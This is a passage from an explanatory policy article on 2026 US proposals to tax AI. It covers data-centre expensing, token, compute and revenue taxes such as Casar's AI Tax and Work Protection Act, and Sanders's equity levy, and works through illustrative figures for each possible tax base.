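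Cutting payroll taxes would be difficult because Congress would have to replace the lost revenue. The taxes bring in $1.8 trillion a year, or almost $120 billion for each percentage point of the 15.3% rate.

Slower write-offs raise money but have less effect on the choice between workers and machines. Spreading the deduction for the $250,000 machine over five years costs the company about $950 a year at a 5% discount rate, less than a third of the $3,022 it would save by not employing the worker. The price of the $50,000 AI subscription would rise by even less, about $600, if equipment accounts for half of the supplier's costs and the supplier passes on the whole increase.

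Slower write-offs could also reduce employment. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a study in which counties highly exposed to faster write-offs had 2% more employment than less exposed counties, with no change in wages. Zwick cited another study, in which companies that bought more equipment because of the tax break hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Ending the break might therefore help some workers threatened by automation and hurt others.

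### Senator Wyden's plan for data centres

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to end expensing for new data centres only. The committee's Democratic staff published the plan on 6 August 2026 in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. They expect large technology companies to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres this year and argue that these companies don't need the incentive. New data centres would also lose tax benefits for investing in poor areas and for real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own property and pay little or no corporate tax.

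This goes beyond equal treatment. A company could still deduct an engineer's salary at once, but would have to wait to deduct the chips the engineer uses. A manufacturer could still deduct the cost of a welding robot at once, even though the robot may replace workers more directly than a data centre does.

Wyden would also create a tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts, at a "low single-digit rate". It would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators and small in-house IT departments. All but the largest companies would get a reduction for older equipment, so a data centre with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less.

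A company that runs its own AI in its own data centre makes no sale for the government to tax. For the largest operators and customers, the staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts as the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. The suggested thresholds are $25 billion of data-centre assets or $2 billion a year in spending on data-centre services.

A low tax rate on receipts can take a large share of profit. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) shows that a 4% tax on receipts can take 40% or even 200% of net income, depending on costs. A data centre with $100 million in sales and $90 million in costs would pay $4 million of its $10 million profit. With $98 million in costs, it would owe the same $4 million on a profit of $2 million.

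Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation did not estimate the revenue from Wyden's plan, but they did estimate it for a narrower bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July. The bill would deny expensing to data centres that devote at least 20% of their use to AI, unless the buildings meet a high environmental standard. They expect it to raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but to lose $1.1 billion in 2036, as companies claim the deductions they had to postpone. Over ten years, they expect it to raise $29.9 billion. If that money were spent on payroll tax cuts, it would save about $13 a year on a $50,000 salary.

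On 23 October Wyden released draft text for the data-centre taxes alongside a separate bill on unemployment insurance, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The tax draft would also end research tax credits for data centres. The unemployment bill would set minimum standards for benefits, cover gig workers and pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI. Beraja and Zorzi's model supports giving displaced workers money while they can't borrow, and this bill comes closer to that than either tax change does.

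Lautz and colleagues warn that the taxes could drive data centres abroad. Scott Lincicome, Michel's colleague at Cato, worries that blocking data centres would do the same, but he thinks American demand is strong enough for companies to build them without subsidies, Thomson Reuters reports. If he is right, ending expensing would reduce investment only slightly, but it would also do little to slow the replacement of workers.

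## How did taxing compute enter mainstream US debate in 2026?

The AI industry helped start this debate. In May 2025, more than a year before Wyden's plan, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% levy on AI revenue, which Bloomberg Government calls a token tax. He said little about how the government should use the money. At the time, he was also predicting that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

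Late in 2025 Anthropic published a policy paper on AI's economic effects. People at a symposium the company held floated taxes on tokens and on robots, according to Muresianu in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*. Anthropic has also called for national sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

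Amodei had a practical reason for wanting a tax on his own industry. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), he told billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such a policy, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". A 3% levy would cost a company with $10 billion of revenue $300 million a year, while the bill Bernie Sanders introduced that June would take half of the company's shares.

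Economists were meanwhile debating whether AI weakens their usual case against taxing machines: that machines raise wages by making workers more productive. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this stops being true once AI and robots are advanced enough, according to a *New York Times* survey excerpted in TaxProf Blog. A better oven lets a baker bake more bread and earn more, but an oven that ran the bakery by itself would not raise the baker's pay. Albrecht replied that the usual case holds until robots have taken over completely.

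Korinek and Lockwood's paper of 8 January 2026 described a similar future in two stages. First, AI erodes income from labour, so governments have to rely more on taxing what people buy. Later, human consumption may also shrink as a share of the economy, and by Brookings's summary, they think it may then make sense to tax the resources AI systems accumulate. Until then they oppose compute taxes, which they compare to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution" in a passage quoted by Moneywise. Their paper therefore gave politicians academic support for a token tax on consumers, but not for a compute tax. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though the company had no input into the paper.

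### From March to the *Wall Street Journal* article

By March, Andrew Yang was campaigning for a tax on computing power (Cato Institute, 2026). He wanted the revenue to go directly to ordinary people rather than into the general budget, according to PYMNTS. Unlike the value-added tax he proposed in his 2020 campaign, a compute tax would slow automation, because businesses couldn't reclaim it unless Congress wrote in a refund.

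In an April paper on industrial policy, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, or new taxes related to automated labour, to pay for social programmes. It also proposed a public wealth fund with stakes in AI companies and in "the broader set of firms adopting and deploying A.I.", according to an excerpt on TaxProf Blog. These proposals would have had little effect on OpenAI at first. It makes no profit, so a higher corporate tax rate would cost it nothing for now, and the fund would also hold stakes in its customers.

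Tom Steyer proposed a token tax for California that would charge large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process and put the revenue into a sovereign wealth fund. Steyer never named the fraction, and some fractions of a cent would stop most businesses from buying tokens. A tenth of a cent per token, for example, comes to $1,000 per million tokens, which is 2,000 times the 50 cents that Mark Cuban gave as an upper limit.

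The *Wall Street Journal* published its article on the compute tax on 6 May. Korinek, whose own paper rejects compute taxes, told the newspaper that the idea had become "much more mainstream in the last three months". Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, endorsed a compute tax as a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht quotes Johnson's remark in order to attack it.

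Korinek knows most of the people involved in this debate, so it may have looked larger to him than to others. But Yang, OpenAI and Steyer had all made proposals that spring, and newspapers were publishing arguments against them. A week before the *Journal*'s article, Bloomberg Government's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) accepted that the threat to jobs was real but opposed "trying to hold back the tide". On 18 May, however, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress.

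### Proposals in Congress

On 27 May, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax. Her statement *Why We Need to Tax AI* (2026) warned that AI could concentrate wealth further. In an accompanying article in *Time*, she proposed an excise tax on the energy data centres use, and she also wanted a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax. The revenue would help provide health care, guaranteed jobs and affordable education, which goes far beyond helping displaced workers. The wealth tax would presumably have to pay for much of this.

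Other Democrats preferred to tax tokens. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator in Michigan, wanted a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships. Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would use its revenue to build homes and infrastructure and to fund child and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona took longer to settle on a tax. In the spring he wanted AI companies to make a "contribution" to an AI Horizon Fund for workers, and told Bloomberg Tax only that a tax was possible. The bill he introduced on 24 September would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies and spend the money on worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, as Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, reports.

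Bernie Sanders's bill of 18 June goes furthest. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies, payable in shares. A company worth $100 billion with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100 to a public fund. An investor with 10 shares would own 5% of the company instead of 10%, and the value of that stake would fall from $10 billion to about $5 billion. The fund could make yearly payments to Americans.

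The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. For companies that develop or sell models, it would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Compute would therefore help determine who pays, but not how much. A company that sells AI alongside other products, such as office software, would have 90 days to split in two, because the bill bars the AI business from sharing owners or directors with the rest.

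The LPE Project values the public's half at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 4% of that a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get a little over $800. But the companies would first have to earn that money, and several of the best known still lose money. The fund could sell shares instead, but large sales would lower the price of the shares it kept.

The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who see public ownership as a way to give people a voice in companies' decisions. They also acknowledge that it would give the Treasury an interest in keeping share prices high. Tad DeHaven of Cato gives this problem more weight, noting that the government buys from AI companies, investigates them and can prosecute them. He doubts that it could stay neutral while owning half of them. He also rejects the comparison with Alaska's oil fund, because Alaska already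 owned or controlled its oil.

Republicans were divided. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota feared that a tax would send AI development to China, while Josh Hawley of Missouri called the effort to tax AI companies "not bad". President Trump said in June that he would meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes in them, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. Some form of public ownership may therefore have a better chance of bipartisan support than a token tax, though Trump did not propose taking half of any company's shares.

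### Gates's essay of August 2026

Gates returned to the subject on 26 August with *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), an essay of nearly 6,000 words with only a few paragraphs on the tax. Going Concern's *Bill Gates Proposes a Tokens and Robots Tax* reproduces those paragraphs. Gates expects AI to push people into different jobs, for which they will need retraining and other support. He also expects them to work less and pay less income tax, so revenue will fall when governments need it most. He adds that an employer pays payroll tax on a new worker but can usually write off a robot immediately. However, companies also deduct wages immediately.

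He proposes to "tax AI tokens and robots". The money would pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He wants it to reach people who lose their jobs, people whose hours or wages fall, and the places where losses are concentrated. He calls the tax part of a wise response and not the whole solution.

Gates wants the tax to spare "purely beneficial uses" of AI, such as making medicine and education cheaper. This would be very hard to do. In the version of the essay reposted as *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he also lists triaging patients among the tasks AI may take from trained workers. A hospital that uses AI for triage makes medicine cheaper and needs fewer nurses, and it does both with the same tokens. Congress could exempt all hospitals, but that would also exempt some of the job losses Gates is worried about. Summers raised the same difficulty about robots in 2017.

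Gates agrees with his critics that the tax isn't efficient, but he replies that they overlook the value of work to individuals and society. He also argues that faster innovation will make it possible to accept some inefficiency in return for keeping people employed. Shiller made a similar argument about towns in 2017. Gates's reply is a reasonable answer to anyone who counts only output, but it assumes that the tax would keep people employed.

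In one of Gates's own examples, a robot tax probably wouldn't save the worker's job. He describes a $20-an-hour worker who loses a job to a $10-an-hour robot. With the employer's payroll tax, the worker costs $21.53 an hour. If the government charged the robot both halves of the payroll tax on a $20 wage, the robot would cost $13.06 an hour, and the employer would still save $8.47 an hour by replacing the worker. Saving the job would take a tax of $11.53 an hour, more than the robot itself costs. The $3.06 tax would raise about $6,000 a year for each full-time job, which could help retrain the worker.

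That may be why Gates also wants to set aside "Human Reserved" jobs, which machines could do but society decides to keep for people. He told Axios that a very extreme version of this might initially protect 40% of jobs (*Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI*).

| | 2017 interview | 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| What to tax | Robots that take over workers' jobs | AI tokens and robots |
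| How much | "A similar level" to the worker | No rate or benchmark |
| Why | To replace lost taxes and give communities time to adjust | The same, and to correct a tax code that favours machines |
| Jobs at risk | Warehouse work, driving and room cleaning, within 20 years | Sales, customer support, software and paralegal work first, then some construction and hospitality jobs by the end of the decade |
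| Uses to spare | None named | Uses that only do good, such as cheaper medicine and education |
| What the money is for | Moving workers into elder care, teaching and help for children with special needs | Retraining, the safety net and places that lose many jobs |
| Answer to worries about innovation | Slower adoption gives governments time to find out what works | A richer society can afford some inefficiency |

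Gates had also become much less confident about where displaced workers would go. In 2017 he had recommended elder care, but in 2026 he wrote that nobody can tell a 55-year-old construction worker to work in an elder care facility and expect them to find it fulfilling. He also now saw the tax as a much larger project, and told Axios that he was talking about a change to the tax system "greater than any in my lifetime". A month after the essay, in the interview with Ezra Klein, he returned to a benchmark like his 2017 one, calling for the same payroll tax on human and machine labour.

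The response was friendlier than in 2017, though not everyone was supportive. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, wrote in GeekWire that he would "sign the robot tax tomorrow" but rejected the reserved jobs. According to Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, told Fox Business that he disagreed with the tax. A tax on tokens would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

### What had changed since 2017

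In 2017 politicians worried mostly about machines in factories and warehouses. By 2026 AI could also do office work, which people used to move into when machines took over farm and factory jobs. Gates argues that history is a poor guide because the move from farms to offices took generations and led to jobs that needed human thinking, which AI can now replace. He also told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that because AI is spreading through the whole economy, no industry will have room for the workers another lets go.

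Opponents of AI taxes dispute this. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, expects automation to lower prices, leading people to buy and invest more, which creates jobs. This has usually happened in the past, but it happens only if companies need people to produce the additional goods and services, and Gates doubts that they will.

Companies had also changed how they buy automation. A tax official in 2017 would have had to look for robots in thousands of factories. Many businesses now rent AI from a few suppliers that already bill by the token. If a supplier has 100,000 business customers, the government can collect a token tax from one company instead of 100,000. Casar told the *New York Times* that tokens are the unit AI companies "currently use to sell A.I.", though he worried that they would redefine the token to avoid the tax. His bill therefore uses revenue as a second measure.

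Public worry about AI's effect on jobs had also grown. In a Pew Research Center survey published in August 2026 and reported by Pringle, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs.

People can expect job losses without supporting a tax, and groups with political aims sponsored the polls that asked about taxes. Ramzanali cites an October poll for Project 270 in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers. That wording combines an unpopular taxpayer with a popular use of the money, and doesn't mention that prices might rise. Support would probably fall if opponents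 campaigned on that point.

Supporters of a tax also point to workers' falling share of income. *Death to data centers?* (Dell, 2026) cites official figures showing that labour's share of nonfarm business output fell to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. Michel's objection to such figures applies here because AI chips need replacing after a few years. A boom in data centres could therefore lower labour's share of output even if owners weren't gaining at workers' expense.

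### Has AI reduced employment?

So far, the evidence for job losses is mostly about young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may have hired fewer of them, and some may have found work in other occupations, so the gap doesn't mean that 19% were laid off.

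The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) similarly found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount shows no discernible fall. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians also had a harder time getting jobs that AI hardly affects, so at least part of the decline in Canada must have another cause. Other causes could also explain some of the gap in France and the United States.

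These findings don't show the mass unemployment that several of the tax proposals assume. Roll Call reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. His company has an interest in calming people down, but the employment figures support him for now. The figures may also be an early sign of a larger effect, because companies can stop hiring long before they lay people off. German manufacturers similarly adjusted to robots mainly by hiring fewer young people.

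If AI mainly reduces hiring, a tax on layoffs would collect little. A token tax would still raise money, but retraining schemes for people who have lost their jobs wouldn't help graduates who never got one. Gates doesn't include these graduates in his list of those who should benefit, although his essay identifies young workers as the group that has suffered so far.

The effect on tax revenue is just as uncertain. In the non-profit Windfall Trust's worst case, job losses cut revenue in developed countries by 15%, according to Bloomberg Government. The Congressional Budget Office said in 2024 that revenue could fall if displaced workers ended up in worse-paid jobs or none, but that AI might create enough new work to make up for it.

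### After the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November improved the prospects for an AI tax, but not by enough to make one likely soon. By 5 November Democrats had won 253 of the 435 House seats, with 27 races undecided, according to *Dems Put Wealth Taxes on the Agenda* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). They also appeared to have won the Senate, though counting continued in Alaska and Mississippi, where they were ahead. Their leaders were vague about what they would do with power, according to *Here's what Democrats will do with their new majorities* (Cusack, 2026).

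Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can still veto any bill. To override him, Democrats would need two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. Even if they had won all 27 undecided races, they would have had 280. An AI tax therefore needs either Trump's consent or some Republican votes. In *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, Colgren (2026) expects narrow, bipartisan tax measures to do better than sweeping ones.

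AI taxes also have to compete with other tax increases. Rosenberg and Rainey report that Democrats are still interested in wealth taxes, even though California's voters seemed to have rejected one. With 60% of ballots counted, only 45% had supported a 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, after a $300 million campaign against it. Technology companies could pay for a similar campaign against a token tax. Democrats had also campaigned on the cost of living, and Geraghty (2026) was already contrasting that with their plans to raise taxes in *Now Elected, Democrats Want to Raise Taxes*. That criticism would be easier to make of a token tax that raised the price of AI services than of a tax on billionaires.

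The idea had nevertheless gained some unexpected supporters, including Dell, an energy investor, who on 3 December proposed a tax on tokens or compute. It would be modelled on the royalties and state extraction taxes that oil and gas companies pay, which together bring in $40 billion to $45 billion a year. Dell suggests using the revenue for Social Security, retraining or a sovereign wealth fund. The comparison with royalties is weak, because they go to whoever owns the oil, and the public doesn't own the computing. Extraction taxes are a better comparison, since states also charge them on privately owned oil. But companies can often choose where to build their next data centre, whereas they can't move an oil field to another state.

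By early December Congress had passed none of these taxes. Sanders, Casar and Kelly will have to reintroduce their bills in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends.

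## What exactly would a compute tax be charged on?

A compute tax could be charged on AI chips, the hours they run or the electricity they use. Representative Greg Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, would instead tax AI companies on their tokens or revenue, which the press often calls a compute tax too. The choice of what to tax affects who pays, how easily they can avoid it and whether the tax would shrink as AI becomes more efficient.

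A hypothetical company answers 100 million customer queries a year for online retailers and charges 3 cents an answer, or $3 million a year. It owns 40 AI chips that cost $25,000 each and runs each one for 5,000 hours a year. Each chip uses 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling. An average answer takes 10,000 tokens, because the model has to read the customer's order history and the retailer's rules before it replies. Other suppliers sell similar tokens for $2 per million. The government wants to collect $120,000 a year from the company. All these figures are illustrative.

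### Chips

The owner would pay a tax on chips, or the importer would if Congress collected it as a tariff. The example company's chips are worth $1 million, so the rate would have to be 12% a year. Companies already keep invoices and equipment lists to claim deductions, but these don't show what a used chip is worth. A company that deducted the full price at once lists the chip at zero in its tax records. Congress would therefore need its own schedule of how quickly chips lose value.

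If Congress taxed only chips above a certain performance, manufacturers could design chips that fell just below it. Nvidia did this after the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, slowing the links between chips so it could still sell a version there. Owners could also avoid the tax by putting their chips in another country. The example company could answer American shoppers from a data centre in Canada and owe nothing. States have so far tried to attract data centres, and Ramzanali lists sales tax exemptions and property tax reductions among the policies that have helped fund the AI boom.

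### Chip-hours and operations

The company's chips run for a combined 200,000 hours a year, so a tax of 60 cents per chip-hour would also raise $120,000. The data-centre operator would pay it. Cloud companies, which rent out computing, already bill many customers by the hour. A company that uses its own chips has no such bills, so tax officials would have to rely on its internal logs.

A new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a tax per chip-hour would encourage owners to replace old chips sooner. Congress could tax arithmetic operations instead, but multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and AI developers often switch to shorter numbers to save money. The law would need a table for converting between operations on numbers of different lengths, and somebody would have to update it for each generation of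 chips.

Albrecht expects an American compute tax to push training to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes. Training is easier to move than customer service because nobody is waiting for a reply, though replies to the retailers' customers could also come from abroad.

### Electricity

The 40 chips use 250,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so a tax on their electricity would have to be 48 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise $120,000. If the electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax would be six times its price. Electricity is a small part of what AI costs, so a tax on it has to be very high to raise the price of an answer much.

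The rate actually proposed in Congress is far lower. Days after Casar introduced his bill, Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, Thomson Reuters reports. In a data centre that large, the tax on the example company's chips would be $2,500, less than 0.1% of the company's revenue. Salinas would spend the money on public lands, affordable housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup, so her tax is better understood as compensation for the effects of data centres than as a response to job losses.

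Measuring electricity is easy, since utilities already do it to bill their customers. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) wants data centres to fully disclose their energy and water needs so that communities can plan, but a tax could work without such disclosure. The tax would require extra meters at data centres that generate their own power. Meters can't separate AI from other work, so a data centre that streams films would pay the same rate as one that uses AI to answer customers. An operator could also avoid the tax by dividing its chips among sites of less than 1 megawatt each, unless the law added together sites with the same owner.

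### Tokens by number

AI suppliers already count tokens to bill their customers. The example company processes a trillion tokens a year, so it would owe $120,000 at a tax of 12 cents per million. At Mark Cuban's upper limit of 50 cents, it would owe $500,000, a sixth of its revenue.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to identify one token when digital things can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged". Each developer decides how its models split up text, so a long word might be one token in one model and three in another. If the example company redesigned its model so that each token covered twice as much text, it would halve its tax while answering just as many queries. But it would have to retrain the model, so a small tax might not be worth avoiding.

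Irwin and colleagues, who argued for token taxes in March, want cloud companies to help check the token counts. According to Paper Notes' *Token Taxes* (2026), auditors would first verify tokens without access to the inside of the model, then apply tax rates based on norms, and finally inspect the system itself. Cloud companies can provide independent evidence about customers who rent their chips, but not about a company that owns its chips, and some of the largest cloud companies sell their own AI models.

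A fixed charge per token also doesn't adjust to price. Twelve cents per million tokens is 6% of the $2 price in the example, but it would be 0.8% of a $15 price and 120% of a 10-cent price. The AI Daily Brief reports that token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years. If the $2 price fell to 1 cent, the tax would be 12 times the price. Buyers often move to newer, more expensive models instead of keeping the whole saving, but the charge would still need constant revision.

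The newsletter also quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who asked people to "imagine a bit tax in 1995". A tax of a hundredth of a cent on a 10-kilobyte email would have seemed harmless then. At the same rate, the tax on a 3-gigabyte film would now be $30.

### Tokens by value

A tax set as a percentage of the tokens' value avoids both problems. At $2 per million, the example company's tokens are worth $2 million, and a 6% tax raises $120,000. If each token covered twice as much text, buyers would pay about twice as much per token, and the tax on the same amount of text would stay about the same. The tax would also fall if the price of tokens fell.

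The supplier would pay the tax, and its invoices would show the value of any tokens it sold. But the example company sells answers rather than tokens, so someone would have to estimate the market price of its tokens. The company would naturally compare its model with the cheapest on the market. If officials accepted a price of $1 per million tokens, the tax would fall to $60,000. The same problem arises when a supplier gives tokens away or includes them in a larger subscription.

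### Revenue

A 4% tax on the company's $3 million of sales would raise the $120,000 from figures that its accountants already prepare. The tax is easy to calculate for a company that sells only AI, but if a company sells a $30 office package with a chatbot in it, nobody knows how much of the $30 is AI revenue. The company could declare the chatbot free and raise the price of the word processor. A retailer that ran its own model would have no AI revenue to tax. Senator Ron Wyden's data-centre plan deals with a similar gap by estimating minimum receipts for the largest operators.

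A tax on sales can handle foreign competition better than a tax on chips or electricity, because only the sales tax can be based on where the customer is. The AI Daily Brief warns that a tax on suppliers would amount to a subsidy for foreign ones, because American businesses would switch to them. That is true if the tax depends on where the supplier is. Congress could instead tax sales to American customers, as many countries do when they charge value-added tax on digital services from abroad. A foreign supplier would then owe the same as a domestic one, though it would be difficult to collect from a small supplier with no American office.

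### What happens when each answer needs half the computing?

Suppose the company's engineers halve the computing needed for each answer. They might process each token in half the time, or get the model to use half as many tokens, for example by reading only the relevant part of the order history. The company still answers 100 million queries at 3 cents each.

| Tax | Bill at the start | Each token takes half the time | Each answer uses half the tokens |
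|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of the value of chips | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 60 cents per chip-hour | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 48 cents per kilowatt-hour | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 12 cents per million tokens | $120,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 6% of the value of tokens | $120,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| 4% of revenue | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

*The market price of tokens stays at $2 per million, and the company sells the 20 chips it no longer needs. If it kept them, its tax on chips wouldn't fall.*

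The retailers need no more human staff than before, yet five of the six taxes can fall by half. This is a serious weakness if the tax is meant to replace revenue lost from wages. The result would suit someone who mainly wants data centres to use less electricity, since the tax rewards the company for using less.

The revenue tax would fall too if competitors forced the company to pass its savings on to customers. At 2 cents an answer, the tax would be $80,000. A charge per token wouldn't change with prices. If faster processing halved the market price of tokens, the company would still owe $120,000, which would be 12% of the tokens' value instead of 6%.

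### Casar's bill

The official record of H.R. 10044, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), describes the bill as imposing a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage". According to a bill tracker's summary, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a company would pay the larger of two amounts each year. One is 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes. The other is 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies.

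The example company would owe $40,000 based on its tokens or $90,000 based on its revenue, so it would pay the larger amount, $90,000. At these rates, the token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. A supplier that sells tokens at the market price will never reach that point. The bill would therefore work mostly as an AI revenue tax, despite its official description.

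The token amount matters when a company gives AI away or sells it cheaply. A company whose only product was a free chatbot that processed a trillion tokens would owe $40,000 instead of nothing. Counting transactions with related companies closes another gap, since an AI division could otherwise sell $3 million of answers to a sister company for $1.

The bill would tax the value of tokens rather than their number, so the tax would hardly change if companies redefined the token, as Casar worries they would. The revenue measure is more useful against companies that stop charging by the token.

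The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. Many customer queries don't need a large model, so a supplier might avoid the tax by using a smaller one that isn't covered. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. If the exemption covered nonprofit hospitals, they could replace nurses with AI untaxed, while commercial hospitals doing the same would pay.

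The Treasury would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, and it could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Transactions would become taxable a year after the bill became law.

The tax would work differently for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, explains that a company using such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Without such a rule, a retailer could avoid the tax by downloading a model and using it to answer customers. Taxing everyone who downloads a model would also tax students and hobbyists.

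But the rule brings back the hardest question about the robot tax, which is how to tell whether a machine has replaced a worker. Suppose two retailers each process a trillion tokens a year on a downloaded model. One has just dismissed its support staff, and the other never had any. If officials valued the tokens at $2 per million, the first would owe $40,000, while the second could argue that it had cut no jobs. The first might reply that it dismissed its staff because sales were poor. Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor, described the bill as taxing certain uses of AI, "especially when they lead to job cuts". Her description fits the open-weight rule, but a company that sells AI would owe the main tax whether or not its customers cut any jobs.

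Casar's office also says the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. The starting rate of 3% would offset only part of that break. If the supplier passed on the whole tax, a $50,000 AI subscription would cost a profitable company $1,185 more after its tax deduction. The company saves $3,022 in payroll tax, also after the deduction, by not employing a worker on a $50,000 salary.

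### Rates that follow unemployment

The 2% and 3% rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less, and would rise if unemployment went higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they believe there are no jobs for them. "The tax starts small, but if unemployment goes up, the tax rate goes up," Casar said on a press call, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

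The rate would rise whatever the cause of the unemployment. If the tax had existed during the 2020 lockdowns, AI companies would have faced a higher rate because of job losses they hadn't caused, unless the Treasury had stepped in. AI could also hurt workers without raising unemployment, by pushing them into jobs with lower pay or fewer hours. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study such effects, but those effects wouldn't change the tax rate.

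All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a Work Protection Administration within the Labor Department, which would award grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to employ people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. Each job would have to offer at least 30 hours of work a week, health insurance and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and a human would have to do the main duties. Up to 20% of the fund could go to training.

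In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) argued against relying on training alone. He compared training during mass unemployment to offering "swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". His model was the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression.

The agency would give priority to permanent jobs, which fits poorly with a tax rate that falls when unemployment does. A child-care centre that used a grant to hire ten people during a slump would have to find other money for their wages after the recovery or let them go. The rate could fall without reducing revenue if AI sales had grown enough, but that growth is not guaranteed.

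### Why the May version was different

Casar set out an earlier version of the tax in the same 28 May article in *The American Prospect*. To prevent companies from manipulating token counts, he wanted to measure both the number of tokens and the computing power used to train and run models. AI suppliers would pay the tax, at a higher rate for use by big corporations than for use by individuals. His office's summary of the August bill mentions neither computing power nor the higher corporate rate.

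Computing power would be an imperfect check on the number of tokens, because the ratio between the two can change for legitimate reasons. If the example company made its tokens twice as long, it would report half as many while its chips still ran for 200,000 hours, and officials might notice. But if its engineers reduced the computing needed for each answer, its chip-hours would fall without any attempt to avoid the tax. Officials would have to work out why the ratio had changed, and at a fast-moving company it might change every few months.

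Congress would also have needed separate rates for tokens and computing, since it can't compare a million tokens with a chip-hour. The August bill states both amounts in dollars, so it can charge the larger. It also relies more on sales records, which companies already need for their accounts. Casar may also have had political reasons for the change, but these practical advantages are large.

A developer can spend a year training a model before selling anything. The May version would have taxed the computing power as the developer used it, but the revenue tax that replaced it raises nothing until the developer has customers. That is a disadvantage if the aim is to slow the development of new models. It matters less if the tax is meant to pay for jobs, because a model that nobody uses yet hasn't replaced anyone.

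### Is compute easier to define than a robot?

Albrecht thinks compute is as hard to define as robots are. A chip training a language model would clearly count, but he asks whether a chip drawing video game graphics, a laptop running code or a phone correcting spelling would too. He argues that companies will relabel their computing to avoid the tax if the definition is narrow, and that a broad definition will cover everything with a processor. He points out that tax practitioners had the same trouble defining robots, and asks whether cash machines would count as robots.

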